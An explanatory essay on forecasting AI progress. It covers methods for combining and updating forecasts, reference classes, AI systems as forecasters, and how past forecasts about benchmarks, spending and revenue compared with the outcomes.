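Forecasters should average the probabilities, not the doubling times. Averaging the three doubling times with the same relative weights gives 6.8 months, which implies a 94% chance. That is too high because a single average doubling time doesn't reflect the possibility of slow or no growth.

A pause that removed a full year of progress would leave only 7.75 months of growth, and the same calculation would give 48%. With a 10% chance of such a pause, the overall probability is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 48% = 81%. If there is also a 20% chance that METR publishes no valid estimate, the probability falls to 0.8 × 81% = 65%.

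The next table shows how the final answer depends on the guesses. The weights are for doubling times of four, seven and 12 months and for no growth, in that order.

| Weights on the trends | 5% chance of no valid estimate | 20% chance | 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 20, 10, 0 | 87% | 73% | 55% |
| 40, 35, 20, 5 | 77% | 65% | 49% |
| 10, 30, 40, 20 | 57% | 48% | 36% |

Moving from the fastest to the slowest set of weights lowers the middle column by 25 points. Raising the chance of no valid estimate from 5% to 40% lowers the middle row by 28 points. A forecaster could spend weeks studying the slope of METR's trend and still be wrong because she had not thought about METR's plans. The calculation treats the parts as independent. They probably aren't, because faster progress makes it harder for METR to keep its tasks long enough.

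### Combining forecasts

Good evidence supports averaging forecasts. Armstrong reviewed 30 comparisons and found that a simple average had about 12.5% less error than the typical forecast that went into it. Working in teams also helps. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* reports that the teams were 23% more accurate in the first year.

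The project's algorithms also pushed the average away from 50%. If *p* is the average, one common formula is

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ),

where *a* is greater than 1. With *a* at 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. This makes sense when each person knows something the others don't, because their combined evidence is stronger than anyone's own. It would be a mistake if they all reached 70% by reading the same METR chart.

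A few good forecasts can be better than many. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that in a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, a team of the ten best AI systems scored about 12 points more per question than a team of all 274. A forecaster should also try to find out why another forecast differs from hers before averaging the two. Steinhardt put the chance of Biden's resignation, impeachment or the end of the presidency at 2%, while the betting site PredictIt had resignation alone at 22%. Steinhardt wrote that this confused him. Averaging the two would have given 12%, and Biden served his full term.

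### Updating in small steps

In 2020, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied more than 400,000 forecasts from the same tournament. The most accurate forecasters updated often and by small amounts, while weaker ones tended to stick to their first forecast or make rare, large changes. This does not prove that small updates cause accuracy, because people who start with a good forecast have less to correct.

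Cotra's forecast shows when updating in small steps may be too slow. Weeks after she made it, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from five hours in late November 2025, a four-month doubling time would have predicted 7.6 hours and a seven-month doubling time 6.3 hours. Because the measurement was so noisy, a result of 12 hours was only about 1.3 times as likely under the faster trend as under the slower one. Someone who had given each trend a 50% probability should have raised the faster one to only 56%.

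Cotra went further and called her January forecasts "much too conservative". She was proved right that spring, when Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. The 56% is correct only if one of the two trends is true. When a result is well above both, the forecaster should also ask whether she has left out a faster trend.

Newer evidence can also change the answer to the 8-hour question. Naam compares his company figures with 80% horizons predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The predicted horizons are about 6.2 hours for Google, 41 times his figure, and about 8.8 hours for OpenAI, 33 times his figure. If we start from those values in late November 2026 and keep the other assumptions, the probability rises from 65% to 68% with the Google value and 74% with the OpenAI one. The increase is small because most of the remaining doubt is about a pause and whether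 METR will publish a valid estimate. Horizons predicted from other tests are also not METR measurements. The 80% estimates in METR's November update are worth checking before using this example, since a valid one of 8 hours or more would settle the question.

### When the reference class settles the answer

For the 8-hour question, a forecaster can extend METR's series. The forecast for whether AI will be able to do nearly all human work by the end of 2030 can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference class.

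This has never happened, so she might use Laplace's rule. After *n* trials without success, the rule gives a probability of *r*/(*n* + 1 + *r*) that at least one of the next *r* will succeed. But she has to decide what counts as a trial. For example, she could count every year since 1956, when the field of AI began, or only the years since 2012, when deep learning took off.

| What counts as a trial | Chance by the end of 2030 |
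|---|---|
| Each year since 1956, with a 1 in 300 chance in the first year | 1% |
| Each year since 1956 | 5% |
| Each year since 2012 | 21% |
| Each unit of research effort, if effort triples every year | 99% |

The first row changes Laplace's assumption that the first trial had a 50% chance of success, which seems far too high for 1956. If that chance is *f*, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is 1/(1/*f* + *n*). Steinhardt recommends a report by Tom Davidson that chooses *f* from broader classes, such as ambitious technologies that a scientific field is seriously trying to develop. In 2021, Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

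The probability in the last row is high because Laplace's rule treats each unit of effort as a new chance to succeed, and at that growth rate researchers' total effort by the end of 2030 would be about 81 times their total so far.

Averaging over many classes, as Steinhardt advises, doesn't help much here. The four rows average 32%, but the first three average 9%, so the result depends on whether the forecaster thought to count effort. The rows based on years probably give too little weight to recent research, since they count 1957 and 2026 equally. The last row probably gives it too much, since researchers find the easiest ideas first. A reasonable answer is somewhere in the very wide range between them.

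Some people reject all such reference classes because they see AI as a new kind of technology. No earlier invention could do the work of inventors, so the record of earlier inventions may be a poor guide to how quickly this one will arrive. The usual reply is that everyone relies on some comparison, including those who say AI is unique. A person who expects human-level AI by 2030 because AI's test scores have been rising quickly is using AI's recent past as a reference class with only one member.

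Base rates are a reasonable check on a forecaster who is almost certain either way, but these are too weak to overrule direct evidence about what AI systems can do. It is usually more useful to ask narrower questions for which there are data, and to accept that any estimate of the chance of human-level AI could be several times too high or too low.

### Whether tournament skill carries over

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly closed within a year. Sempere, whose group Samotsvety has forecast AI progress, gives several reasons to doubt that their skill extends to forecasting AI decades ahead.

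The most basic problem with long-range forecasting is the lack of feedback. A forecaster can learn from hundreds of short-term questions, but she can't check a forecast about 2040 until 2040. In the meantime, she may rely on habits that work only over short periods, such as assuming that things will change more slowly than people think.

Scoring can reward such habits for a long time. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who always says 0% will have a better record than one who always says 2%. There is a 67% chance that it won't happen within 20 years. Selecting the people with the best records could therefore favour those who ignore rare, large changes.

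The probability also depends on which superforecasters you ask. Sempere notes that Samotsvety expected more transformation from AI than the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of existential risk. Both groups had good records on other questions, so we can't decide which to believe from their records alone.

Forecasters may also fail to consider the true outcome. Sempere points out that observers of AI generally failed to foresee the rise of large language models. Changing the weights on a list of trends can't correct for a trend that is missing. Some questions also give people no reason to answer honestly. For example, if AI makes everyone extremely rich, a prize for having predicted it will be worth very little.

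Sempere doesn't conclude that people should give up on forecasting AI. He thinks alternatives such as writing scenarios may rely on even more confidence that we know roughly what is coming, and may make it harder to notice when every hypothesis is wrong. He wants better data on AI and more questions that bear on actual decisions.

Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill lasts beyond a few weeks. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as well as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Sempere also mentions a study in which experts' 25-year forecasts about slow-moving political matters had a Brier score of 0.07. But that study concerned rare events such as border changes, for which a good score is easier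 to get. If an event happens 4% of the time, always forecasting 4% scores 0.08 on Brier's original scale. Neither study involved a technology that was changing as quickly as AI.

### AI systems as forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast short-range questions about as well as top humans. Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best bots. The table shows the bots' average score per question against the professionals, as Wilson reports it. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

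| Contest | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four contests. In summer 2026 the *p*-value was 0.935, so the gap could easily have been chance. But the same figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so either side could still have been better. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

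ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's regularly updated set of questions, gives a similar result. In July 2026, the institute found that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on it. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with a company that builds such systems, so his view is not independent, but the test results don't depend on it.

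In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given this only a 15% chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. Only two of the humans in the spring contest's top ten were in the top ten again midway through the summer contest.

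AI may not stay level with human forecasters for long. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander considers whether top humans are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, and he thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond them. A 2010 study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6% on sports results and film revenues. But sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, and Alexander thinks there is more left to predict in politics. On a rough scale where the average person scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, he puts professional superforecasters at 35. Two of his estimates of AI's eventual limit, based on loose analogies, are 56 and 65.

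Developers can also get around part of the feedback problem when they use AI systems. They can give a system only the information available before some past date, have it forecast what happened next, and repeat the exercise with different instructions, which a person who has learned the outcome can't do. The method works only if the language model did not see the outcome in training, which limits how far back developers can go. As a result, it provides plenty of practice on questions that close within months, but very little on forecasts ten or twenty years ahead.

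## How trend forecasts and superforecasters have scored on AI

Since 2021, several groups have made numerical forecasts about AI for specific dates, and some can now be graded. Most groups underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. Their forecasts of AI's effect on the economy have been more accurate, except those for AI companies' revenue.

### The MATH and MMLU forecasts of 2021

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts of the best score AI would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the tests were MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from secondary school to postgraduate level. The third tested whether models could recognise actions in videos, and the fourth whether they could recognise images altered to fool them. Between 60 and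 70 people took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind, competing for a prize pool of $5,000 per test. Steinhardt gives the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score was 6.9% when they started, and they expected it to pass 50% only in 2025. Google's Minerva model passed 50% three years earlier, on the day the question closed. If Google had published a day later, the best score at closing would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% for that date would have been too high. That is a good reason not to judge forecasters on a single date, although their forecasts for later years would have been far too low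 either way.

Low effort may explain part of the error, since the average participant could expect only about $80 per test. Hypermind's website also limited how wide an interval people could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast MATH without that limit, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt himself had been surprised by how high Hypermind's forecasts for 2025 were.

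It is doubtful that this was a failure of superforecasters. Steinhardt used that word for the Hypermind participants in his second report, and in his first he used it for Eli Lifland, whose own forecast for MATH was also much too low. Lifland replied that he was not a "superforecaster (TM)", though he thought some people now used the word for anyone with a good general record. Good Judgment Inc., which grew out of Tetlock's project, holds the trademark. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) applies the term to people whom Metaculus identified from its own tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) uses it more strictly, only for the original superforecasters from the IARPA tournament and people who qualified through high accuracy on Good Judgment's public website. Steinhardt recruited from neither group, so his contest is better evidence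 about experienced forecasters in general than about superforecasters.

Some forecasters did better the next year, though on only two questions. By June 2023, the record on MATH was 69.6%, and GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt graded forecasts he had registered the previous July. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so his forecast was slightly too high, and the MMLU result was at the 66th, so that forecast was too low. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was again far too low. Steinhardt had said at the time that it was too low, because its median of 72.5% was below the 74.2% he thought someone could reach by combining two existing models. He had listed possible sources of improvement one by one, and most of them happened.

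### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested superforecasters in the strict sense. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) grades their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of how well models understand long texts. The last row is about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

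| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters more so. Multiplying the probabilities in each column suggests that the experts' forecasts made these results about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did. That ratio overstates the evidence in the experts' favor because the four questions weren't independent: the rapid improvement of language models drove the results of all four. If they count as a single question, the experts' forecasts made the outcome only two to four times as likely.

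The experts' advantage also disappears when the other subjects are included. Across all 38 questions, the gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Everyone was too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Experts may expect more progress in their own field than outsiders do, which would explain why they were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

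The grading also compared people with two formulas, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts and may have beaten the no-change formula, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. This agrees with Tetlock's earlier studies. However, many questions were easy for the formulas because they were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

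### Forecasts of spending and algorithms

The same forecasters also predicted two of the drivers of AI progress. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, compared their forecasts with the values Epoch AI had taken from past trends for its AI timelines model. The table converts the figures for algorithms from powers of ten to percentages.

| Yearly growth | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
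|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | 34–91% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 23–58% | 41–70% | 62–347% |

The ranges barely overlap, but they are not quite comparable. Epoch AI used research published after the tournament closed, and another table in Hadshar's post gives Epoch's range for algorithms as 124 to 462%. The forecasters' spending rates are averages for 2024 to 2050. Spending could not grow 91% a year for that long, because $60 million would become more than a quadrillion dollars.

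The short-term forecasts are easier to judge. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. One team had noticed that costs seemed stuck at around $10 million. Another pointed out that the trend of the 2010s would have required a training run costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion in 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. They were right that the old trend had broken, but they mistakenly expected very little growth afterwards, partly because they thought companies were running out of text to train on. One team predicted that GPT-4 would not be significantly larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from early 2022.

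For algorithms, the teams could extend a clear trend, as the computing needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years. That is an efficiency gain of 72% a year, above the top of both groups' ranges. One team extended this trend to get a 382-fold improvement by the end of 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030. Others argued that such rates usually fall back towards the average, or that nobody was still trying to improve on this test. The second argument was sensible, since the test's leaderboard was getting no new entries. But as in Cotra's forecast, progress on an old image classifier was a poor guide to the leading models, whose algorithms were improving much faster.

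Epoch AI's model gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI, defined here as world output growing more than 15% in a year, when run with Epoch's own inputs. With the superforecasters' inputs, the median date was 2065. Those inputs gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance at 3.75%. Most of their scepticism therefore came from doubts about whether such inputs would transform the economy, and the test scores cannot resolve those doubts.

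### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel includes more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, as well as members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains that participants see past values for each question where they exist, and that their pay depends on their accuracy. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median expert spent 44. These conditions are better than those in Steinhardt's contest, but the first results are similar.

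In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best earlier models had each solved one. With so few problems, the 95% interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. The forecast for 2026 was very probably too low, but it is less certain that AI had reached the forecast for 2030.

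The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year: 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. With almost eight months left in the year, this estimate was already above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two.

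In the panel's longer forecast, the median expert expected a horizon of 8 hours by 2030. Getting there from 3.4 hours takes 1.2 doublings, so the two medians together imply that the horizon would double about every seven months in 2026 and then take around three years to double again. Each median can come from a different person, so perhaps nobody believed exactly this, but no published trend is nearly that slow. Superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028, so they were less cautious than the experts on this question.

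Todd (2026), a member of the panel, gives figures for two other questions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He writes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, and that the companies passed $100 billion by July. In August 2025, Todd forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The record was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections alone could hardly explain such a large rise.

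### A survey that came close

Another group did much better on FrontierMath. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about where AI would be at the end of the year. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
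|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

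Three of the starting scores rose almost immediately, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. The survey was updated to include o3 a few weeks after it opened, so some participants knew that the FrontierMath record had jumped to 24%. They still expected a large further rise, and their forecast was nearly right. Participants who expected AI to arrive after 2030 scored about as well as the rest, so the results don't simply show that people who expect AI soon are better forecasters.

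Outside the test scores, participants erred in both directions. They predicted about half the actual revenue and three times the actual level of public concern. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on AI's effects in the world than on test scores.

### Todd's ranking and his own misses

Looking back over 18 months, Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and experts somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. He estimates that what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

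The 2022 tournament supports Todd's ordering of superforecasters and experts on AI. The panel supports it only weakly, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups usually gave similar forecasts and that experts expected more progress when the groups disagreed. Some of Todd's figures also need correcting. He gives a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 53% for the end of 2025, or eight problems out of 15, but the institute reports five. He says most people expected a time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached it in April. METR published the figure in May, and it was still below the medians of the experts and superforecasters. He also says the share of work done with AI was 5.7%, above the expected 4%, but the economists' survey described earlier used a recent value of 3.4%. His FrontierMath figure for 2025 agrees with Epoch AI's.

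His account of his own errors is more useful than the ranking. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older rate, so he often forecast something in between, and progress stayed on the faster trend. The size of the error from such a compromise depends on the scale. If a model scores 10% on a test with the slope used in the earlier example of logistic scores, its successors would score 48% after 18 months at the rate Ho and colleagues found before April 2024, and 88% at the rate they found after it. A forecaster who used the average rate would predict 72%. That is a reasonable hedge, since it would have been about as wrong if progress had slowed, but the forecast should include an interval that covers both trends.

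Todd's second mistake was to treat equal percentage-point gains as equally hard. He had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20% (0.71 and 0.81 in log-odds), and much larger than going from 10% to 12% (0.20). Comparing steps by doublings works only for low scores, since a model at 60% cannot double its score. But someone who sees a score rise slowly from 2% to 4% should expect much faster gains soon. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. His forecast of a 6-hour time horizon for the end of 2026 is close to what a four-month doubling time implies.

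AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved such a problem, though mathematicians may need several years to confirm the solution.

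### Where forecasts were right or too high

Most forecasters expected that AI would not have a large effect on output or employment by now, and it hasn't. Extending past growth would have produced the same forecast. Todd agreed with the majority on this, but he may have been too optimistic about revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026.

*AI 2027* was unusual in expecting faster progress than occurred. Its authors estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which would put the world two to five months behind it after 17 months. That is close for such an aggressive scenario, though the authors were assessing their own work. They had also presented the scenario as faster than their median forecast. Its revenue forecast was too low, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue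 was around $65 billion. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the authors moved their dates slightly earlier.

Metaculus forecasters have pushed back their estimate on one well-known question, the arrival date of "weakly general AI". In 2023 they expected it around 2026, but by July 2026 their median was August 2028. The definition may explain part of the delay. It requires a single system to pass several tests, including a particular kind of Turing test and an old Atari game, and companies have little reason to attempt that combination. Even so, the change shows that a forecast of a named milestone can be too early while most test scores rise faster than expected.

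An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar split in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, where forecasters had underestimated progress on tests but overestimated computing power, numbers of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Other forecasts were too bold. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and someone else's estimate of a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

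AI researchers have not always underestimated AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the forecasts that 352 of them made in a survey six years before ChatGPT became popular, and judged them "just right" overall across 32 milestones. Cotra and Piper found that language models surprised researchers, superforecasters and most others in 2022 and 2023, so the underestimates may be concentrated in the period since 2022.

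### Would extending the trend have done better?

The next table compares five forecasts with simple extensions of earlier data. A tournament team calculated the extension for spending at the time, and the others are reconstructions. The two extensions for test scores follow a straight line in log-odds.

| Quantity | Forecast | Plain extension | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2023 | Steinhardt: slightly above 70% | 95% | 69.6% |
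| Cost of the largest training run | Superforecasters: $35 million in 2024 | $200 billion by 2023 or 2024 | About $60 million in 2023 |
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey: $16 billion | $13–19 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath, September 2026 | Todd: 32% by December | 55% or 91% | 94% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Panel: 3.4–3.5 hours | 3.4 or 6.4 hours | At least 3.1 hours by May |

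Extending the jump from 6.9% to 50.3% on MATH would have given far too high a forecast for the following year, and the old spending trend was wrong by a factor of more than 3,000. Survey participants often assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year. Even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, which they did not have, this would have given at most $19 billion, which was too low because revenue grew almost fivefold.

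The results in the last two rows depend on which trend line is used. The FrontierMath record was 2% just before o3 and 24% just after. A line from the first score to the 40.7% of December 2025 reaches 91% by September 2026, while a line from the second reaches only 55%, though the two starting points are a few weeks apart. Todd made his forecast four months before the end of that data. For the time horizon, the panel's medians match METR's original seven-month doubling time almost exactly, so the panelists may have extended a trend after all, using the older of the two.

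These five cases don't show that a trend alone beats a panel, but they do suggest that which trend you choose can matter more than whether you use a trend or a panel. The tournament's 38 questions are better evidence for the simple method, since the Forecasting Research Institute applied one formula to all of them instead of choosing a fit for each.

### How much the record can show

There are far fewer independent tests here than questions. MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, FrontierMath and the Olympiad mostly measure the same advances in language models, so a forecaster who didn't foresee reasoning training would have guessed too low on several of them at once. If companies had hit an obstacle in 2025 instead, the same forecasters might have guessed too high on all of them.

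Grading forecasts early also reveals underestimates before overestimates. A forecast that AI will score 33% by 2030 is proved too low as soon as a model scores higher, but a forecast of 90% can't be proved too high until 2030. Even if the panel's forecasts were too low and too high equally often, nearly all the first errors found would be underestimates. This applies to the LiveCodeBench Pro question and to Todd's forecast of 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but not to Steinhardt's contest or the AI Digest survey, which were graded on fixed dates.

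Reviewers also tend to write about striking misses, and some outcomes are a matter of judgment. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses Cotra's prediction that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She concluded that the prediction had failed, but when she looked more closely, the case was less clear than she had assumed.

Good scores on these questions may be weak evidence of who is right about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with forecasters' estimates of existential risk by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute will be able to grade more of the tournament's forecasts in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.
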